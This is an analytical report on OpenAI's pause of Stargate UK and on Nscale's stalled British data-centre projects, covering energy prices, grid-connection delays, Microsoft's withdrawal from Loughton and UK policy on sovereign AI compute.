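OpenAI paused the project on 9 April 2026, nine days after the end of the first quarter. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026), the company said it was still exploring Stargate UK and would go ahead once conditions, including regulation and the cost of energy, supported long-term investment. It gave no date. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* found about 35 MW of existing data-centre capacity at Cobalt Park, but no construction or planning applications for more. The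 government called the decision disappointing and said it was still talking to OpenAI.

The complaint about energy is well founded. British industry pays more than four times as much for electricity as industry in Norway or the United States, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026).

The complaint about regulation is harder to accept. Most commentators took it to mean copyright. The government had wanted to let AI companies train models on copyrighted work unless the owners opted out, but it retreated after protests from musicians, publishers and others. That dispute was about training models, whereas OpenAI had described Stargate UK as a place to run finished ones. The Next Web, however, argues that a data centre in Britain could expose OpenAI to stricter British rules. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones called the regulatory explanation "laughable", since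 other European countries have similar copyright issues. He thought energy costs and overstretched global investment plans were more likely reasons.

Bloomberg Law linked the pause to OpenAI's effort to rein in spending before a stock market listing. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of information technology for the British government, told Computer Weekly that OpenAI was probably reducing its risks for the same reason, and might also be pressing ministers for clearer support.

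Spending restraint by OpenAI is the best single explanation, because it also fits what happened in Norway. Within a week of the British pause, Nscale had leased the Norwegian capacity once intended for OpenAI to Microsoft. Electricity is cheap at Narvik, so British power prices cannot explain why OpenAI did not sign there. The Norwegian talks may have broken down for a separate reason, such as a better offer from Microsoft. Still, a company trying to limit its commitments before a stock market listing would have had reason to avoid both projects.

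### Why Narvik went ahead without OpenAI

OpenAI's retreat did much less damage in Norway, where Nscale already had Microsoft as a customer, than in the UK. Norway's cheap power probably explains little of the difference, because electricity is only a small part of the cost of an AI data centre. The table compares the cost of a year's electricity for Stargate UK at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, the upper figure for Narvik, and at 20 cents. It uses the consumption per megawatt in Nscale's Narvik applications and the average rent across Nscale's contracts.

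| GPUs | Power | Electricity at 5 cents | Electricity at 20 cents | Rent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 | 18 MW | $6 million | $25 million | $310 million |
| 31,000 | 71 MW | $25 million | $98 million | $1.2 billion |

The extra cost of British power is about 6% of the rent, and it would be only about 10% even if power cost 30 cents a kilowatt-hour. That could wipe out the profit of a company with thin margins like Nscale, and it would matter more on a cheaper contract like Microsoft's first one at Narvik. But for the first 8,000 GPUs the difference is about $19 million a year, which is small compared with the $122 billion OpenAI had just raised.

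Grid access probably mattered more. Narvik had a finished substation and reserved capacity when Microsoft was looking for space. The Next Web reports that a data centre in Britain takes 18 to 24 months to build but three to eight years to connect to the grid, and that requests to connect tripled to 125 GW in the seven months to June 2025. The existing capacity at Cobalt Park might have supported the first 8,000 GPUs, if enough of it was free, but the full 31,000 would have needed about twice what the park had.

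Microsoft's choices support this. It had agreed to take about 23,000 GPUs at Loughton, Nscale's main British site, so British electricity prices did not put it off. It withdrew in October 2026 because late power would badly delay the data centre, according to *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (Seglsten, 2026). At Narvik, where power was available, it had increased its commitment in April. The comparison isn't perfect, because Microsoft also gave up an option to expand in Texas and may have been looking for ways to cut back.

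Microsoft had wanted capacity at Loughton, so it is also hard to blame a lack of demand in Britain. The problem at Cobalt Park was that Nscale had no building under way to offer another customer. At Narvik, Microsoft could expand at a site where it was already a customer, with a grid connection in place and construction in progress.

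## Nscale's place in UK policy on sovereign compute

British ministers promoted Nscale because they wanted much more AI computing capacity in the country and expected private companies to pay for most of it. The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government adopted in January 2025, called for Britain to be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker", with its own national champions. It divided computing capacity into three kinds: sovereign capacity, which the public sector owns or allocates; domestic capacity, which is in Britain but which private companies own and run; and international capacity, which is abroad and which Britain uses through agreements with other countries. By this definition Nscale's British sites are domestic, although ministers and the company have both called them "sovereign".

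### Public computers and private sites

The government's AI Research Resource is a group of publicly funded supercomputers for researchers. It includes Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which NVIDIA (2025) called the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer. In October 2025 Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, told Parliament that the government had committed more than £1 billion to expanding the resource, according to Parallel Parliament's *ICT* (2025). Under the Compute Roadmap of July 2025, the government aims to make the resource at least twenty times larger by 2030.

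The main policy for private data centres is the AI Growth Zone. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes these zones as areas where developers should get faster grid connections, cheaper energy and simpler planning. The government also provides £5 million for each zone, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Centres* (2025), but this is for local skills and AI adoption rather than building data centres, so cheaper energy would be worth more to a developer.

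Ministers also made agreements with AI companies. In July 2025 the government signed a voluntary memorandum with OpenAI, in which the company said it would explore investing in British AI infrastructure. Neither the memorandum nor Stargate UK, which followed two months later, was legally binding.

Nscale belongs to the private part of this policy. When Nscale (2025) announced its British sites with Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, it mentioned no British grant, loan or government contract. The $2.5 billion it had promised to invest in the UK was its own planned spending. It is unclear from ministers' answers to Parliament whether Nscale has received any public money. The clearest state support for the company comes from Norway, whose export finance agency is helping to fund the Narvik site.

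British ministers gave Nscale publicity and political support. Computer Weekly found that a government press release in January 2025 called it "one of the UK's leading AI companies" when it was about eight months old and had not yet been required to file accounts. Two days later, another release called it a "home-grown" success. Lord Stockwood, the investment minister, later wrote to the local council in support of Nscale's Loughton site, according to BTW Media's *Nscale and Microsoft £22bn AI project delayed to 2027 after redesign*. The £22 billion in that headline is Microsoft's whole British investment programme, about eleven times the usual estimate for Loughton.

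### Loughton, from first pledge to lost customer

In January 2025, Nscale announced that it had bought a site in Loughton, a town in Essex just outside London, as part of a plan to invest $2.5 billion (about £2 billion) in British data centres over three years. It also planned to start building several modular data centres elsewhere in the UK that year. However, later reports, including BBC News' *What is the new AI supercomputer planned for Essex?*, give £2 billion as the cost of the Loughton site alone.

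The opening date moved several times.

| Date of plan | Expected opening | Planned chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | late 2026 | up to 45,000 Nvidia GB200s |
| September 2025 | early 2027 | 23,040 Nvidia GB300s |
| Spring 2026 | second quarter of 2027 | Nvidia Vera Rubin, number not given |
| October 2026 | no date; grid power in the early 2030s | no announced customer |

Data Center Map's *Nscale Loughton* gives the January figure of 45,000 GPUs. The September figure of 23,040 is probably lower because it covers only the initial 50 MW, not because Nscale had halved the project. Nscale planned to start at that size and perhaps expand to 90 MW. Running 23,040 GPUs on 50 MW allows about 2.2 kilowatts each, and at that rate 45,000 would need nearly 100 MW, so the January figure must have described the site at its full size. The September plan was also firmer, because Microsoft had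 agreed to use the site for Azure, its cloud service.

Planning caused some of the delay. The site had outline permission from 2024, but Nscale then wanted a building that was 50% taller and had 55% more volume, according to Loughton Town Council's *Minutes of the Meeting held on Monday 16 March 2026* (2026). The council objected in March 2026. Councillors wanted a completely new application and independently verified evidence that the data centre would not strain the local grid or raise residents' costs.

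Nscale told The Telegraph that it expected construction to begin in the second quarter of 2026. Data Centre Review's *Nscale latest to face public backlash over proposed data centre* reported that the company attributed the later opening date to the newer Vera Rubin chips, and that the site was still a scaffolding yard.

Loughton Town Council could only advise, and Epping Forest District Council approved the changes. The town council's *Minutes of the Meeting held on Monday 20 July 2026* (2026) record a petition against the data centre with more than 2,000 signatures and the support of the local MP, Neil Hudson. By then it was too late to contest the permission itself. The minutes also list an application to approve the archaeology arrangements, which developers usually have to settle before they dig, so the main building work had probably not started.

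The grid was a much bigger obstacle. On 13 July, *Nscale’s £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays* (Pratty, 2026) reported that the site's 90 MW connection would not be ready for the planned opening in 2027. On 3 October, *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* (Cawley, 2026) reported a longer delay. According to the Ukrainian technology news site InternetUA (*Запуск найбільшого ШІ-центру Британії відклали щонайменше до 2030 року*, 2026), UK Power Networks, which runs the local electricity network, had told Nscale that it could not supply 90 MW until the early 2030s. Microsoft's chips needed only 50 MW, but it is unclear whether Nscale could have had a smaller supply sooner.

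Microsoft's withdrawal became public on 18 October. The Telegraph, which broke the story, gave no reason (Dina, 2026, *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre weeks before its IPO*). Microsoft declined to comment. The obvious explanation is the delay in supplying power, since a customer that expected the newest chips in 2027 would have little use for the same chips in the 2030s. Loughton now has no publicly announced customer (EconoTimes, 2026, *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center*).

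Nscale blamed an "unfortunate London-wide grid issue" and said that its other contracts with Microsoft were unaffected. It also said it was still committed to Loughton and was looking at other power sources and British sites, Wheatley reported. Nscale could generate electricity at Loughton. It has held talks with Bloom Energy, a Californian company whose fuel cells can make electricity from natural gas, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale’s £2 Billion UK AI Data Center Reportedly Faces Grid Delay*. This could avoid the wait for the grid, but the site would use gas, which the government is trying to remove from the power supply. More than 100 British data-centre projects are considering gas for the same reason, according to The Next Web's *Britain’s flagship AI data centre can’t get the power to switch on*.

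### Why the growth zones did not help

Grid delays like Loughton's are common. In June 2026, 315 data centres were waiting for grid connections in Britain, InternetUA reported, citing the energy regulator Ofgem. Together they had asked for 73 GW. InternetUA gives total national capacity as 45 GW, but that figure is closer to Britain's peak demand. Many of these projects will never be built. Data Centre Review's *Nscale’s £2bn Essex data centre hit by grid delays* (2026) explains that some investors join the queue early, hoping to sell a site with a connection date. This holds up projects that already have money and customers.

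The Greater London Authority puts the wait for a new data-centre grid connection at 7 to 13 years, compared with 3 to 7 years in other European markets. Ofgem is changing the rules to prioritise projects that are ready and that the country needs over those that applied first. In July, the Loughton project had planning permission, financial backing and a customer but was still waiting for a grid connection.

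Growth zones are supposed to solve this problem, but Loughton, where Nscale had a customer but no power, is not in any of the areas Hogan Lovells lists: Oxfordshire, the North East and North Wales. Nscale's other named British site, Cobalt Park, is in the North East zone and had better access to power, but OpenAI never committed to renting there, so Nscale had no customer for it.

### What happened to the 58,640 GPUs

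In September 2025 Nscale said it would install up to 58,640 GPUs in Britain. The total has three parts.

| Project | GPUs | Share of total | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loughton | 23,040 | 39% | Microsoft has reportedly withdrawn |
| Stargate UK | up to 31,000 | 53% | paused; OpenAI never committed |
| Nvidia DGX Cloud | 4,600 | 8% | unclear |

92% of the GPUs were for projects that have lost their customer or never had a firm one. Even on the day of the announcement, only Microsoft's 23,040 GPUs had a clear commitment from a large customer.

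The remaining 4,600 GPUs were for DGX Cloud, a service through which Nvidia offers developers computing power, much of it in other companies' data centres. Nscale's list of its sites doesn't show where they went. They could be at the partner-run site in Hayes, west London, or in Iceland, where Nscale leased space for about 4,600 GPUs two months after the announcement. The matching numbers may be a coincidence, because Nvidia sells this generation of chips in racks of 72, and different customers could easily order 64 racks, which hold 4,608.

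NVIDIA announced up to 120,000 GPUs and up to £11 billion of investment for Britain, to be shared between Nscale, CoreWeave and others. Loughton and the full version of Stargate UK made up about 45% of those GPUs. NVIDIA said the companies would build and operate the data centres by the end of 2026, but Nscale announced the same day that the Loughton chips were scheduled for the first quarter of 2027.

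### Would the sites have been sovereign?

Ministers have defined sovereignty loosely. In a Commons debate published by Westminster Brief, an MP quoted the technology secretary's definition of it as ensuring that the UK has "what it needs to become a global leader in AI". Almost any large data centre could meet that test. Ian Murray, the digital minister, was a little more specific and spoke of "building those capabilities and supply chains here".

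Sovereign compute can mean at least four things: the computers are in Britain, a British company owns them, only British law applies to them, or British users get priority access to them. Each condition protects against a different risk, and a site can meet one without meeting the others.

Nscale's plans clearly met the test of location. Data centres in Britain bring some construction work and tax revenue, shorten the distance data travels and let the government inspect or regulate them. They also help customers who must keep their data in the country. But the 58,640 GPUs planned for Britain were only about a fifth of the 300,000 Nscale planned worldwide, and the two largest British projects remain unbuilt.

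Nscale is legally British, but it has large foreign shareholders and plans to list in New York. Computer Weekly objected to the government calling Nscale "home-grown", partly because most of the company's directors lived overseas and most of its working data-centre capacity was in Norway. A British head office gives ministers more influence than they would have over a purely foreign supplier, but it doesn't guarantee that the company will build in Britain.

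Both British projects would have failed the legal test. Microsoft was to run its cloud service at Loughton, and OpenAI was to run its models at Stargate UK. Both are American companies, and under the US Cloud Act American authorities can order them to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad. Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP and chair of the Commons technology committee, asked Narayan whether ministers or officials had discussed the act's effect on British data sovereignty with Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the software company Palantir.

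She also asked about "entity list tools". The entity list names foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. The United States is very unlikely to put British bodies on it, but a data centre in Essex would still need American chips, software and spare parts, so its location offers limited protection. Public ownership doesn't remove this dependence either, since Isambard-AI also runs on Nvidia chips.

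British users would have had no guaranteed share of the capacity. Nscale said that Loughton would support Azure services and developers across the UK. OpenAI described Stargate UK as mainly for sensitive British work, which comes closest to meeting the test. In their announcements, the companies did not promise to reserve a fixed amount for British customers, and the government gained no stated right to allocate any of it. In a shortage, ministers could direct time on Isambard-AI to a national priority such as a health emergency, but at Loughton they would have had to ask Microsoft or find legal powers to compel it.

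### The argument over relying on Nscale

Payne, Nscale's chief executive, calls sovereign AI infrastructure "key to national resilience, economic growth and strategic autonomy". He argued in September 2025 that the company's sites would give British start-ups and larger businesses the computing power they need. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, presented that month's announcements as a way to use home-grown talent and build sovereign capability. The financial argument for the policy is stronger than the one about autonomy, because private investors lose most of the money if a data centre they paid for fails. Nscale lost a customer because Loughton did not open on time, but there is no sign that the delay has cost the Treasury much.

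Private companies can also work at a scale the government has not attempted alone, and they can move quickly when a building and power are available, as Nscale did in Iceland. At Loughton, Nscale's speed and access to capital could not make up for the missing grid connection. Taco Engelaar of Neara, which makes software for electricity networks, told The Next Web that Britain's hopes for data-centre sovereignty would disappear unless it dealt with the grid.

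Critics are more concerned about how ministers used the announcements. The government publicised Nscale's plans as evidence that its AI policy was working, then treated their delivery as a private matter. When asked what due diligence the government had done before announcing the $2.5 billion investment, Narayan replied in a written answer of 27 March 2026 that delivery and commercial plans were "for the lead private sector investor to confirm". Three days later, he gave the same reply when asked whether anyone had signed a formal contract with Nscale to build Loughton.

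In April, after OpenAI paused Stargate UK, Narayan would not say whether Nscale was still investing in the North East growth zone. Discussions with individual companies were commercially sensitive, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Zones* (2026).

Ministers can reasonably say that they don't control private projects and that a company may have good reasons to keep its contracts confidential. But that defence would be more convincing if they had described the investments as plans from the start. It also doesn't explain why a minister could lobby a council on behalf of the Loughton project when the government would not tell Parliament whether the project had a construction contract.

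The government could have asked for three facts without learning any commercial secrets: the date of the grid connection, whether the customer had signed a binding contract, and whether construction had begun. When the projects were announced in September 2025, asking about contracts would have distinguished Microsoft's 23,040 GPUs from the 31,000 that OpenAI might one day want. Asking for the grid connection date might have exposed the problem at Loughton, depending on what the network operator knew at the time. An early warning would have been useful because the main harm to the public from the failure is lost time. Nscale spent 2026 enlarging and defending a building in Essex, and it is only now looking for other British sites that could get power sooner.
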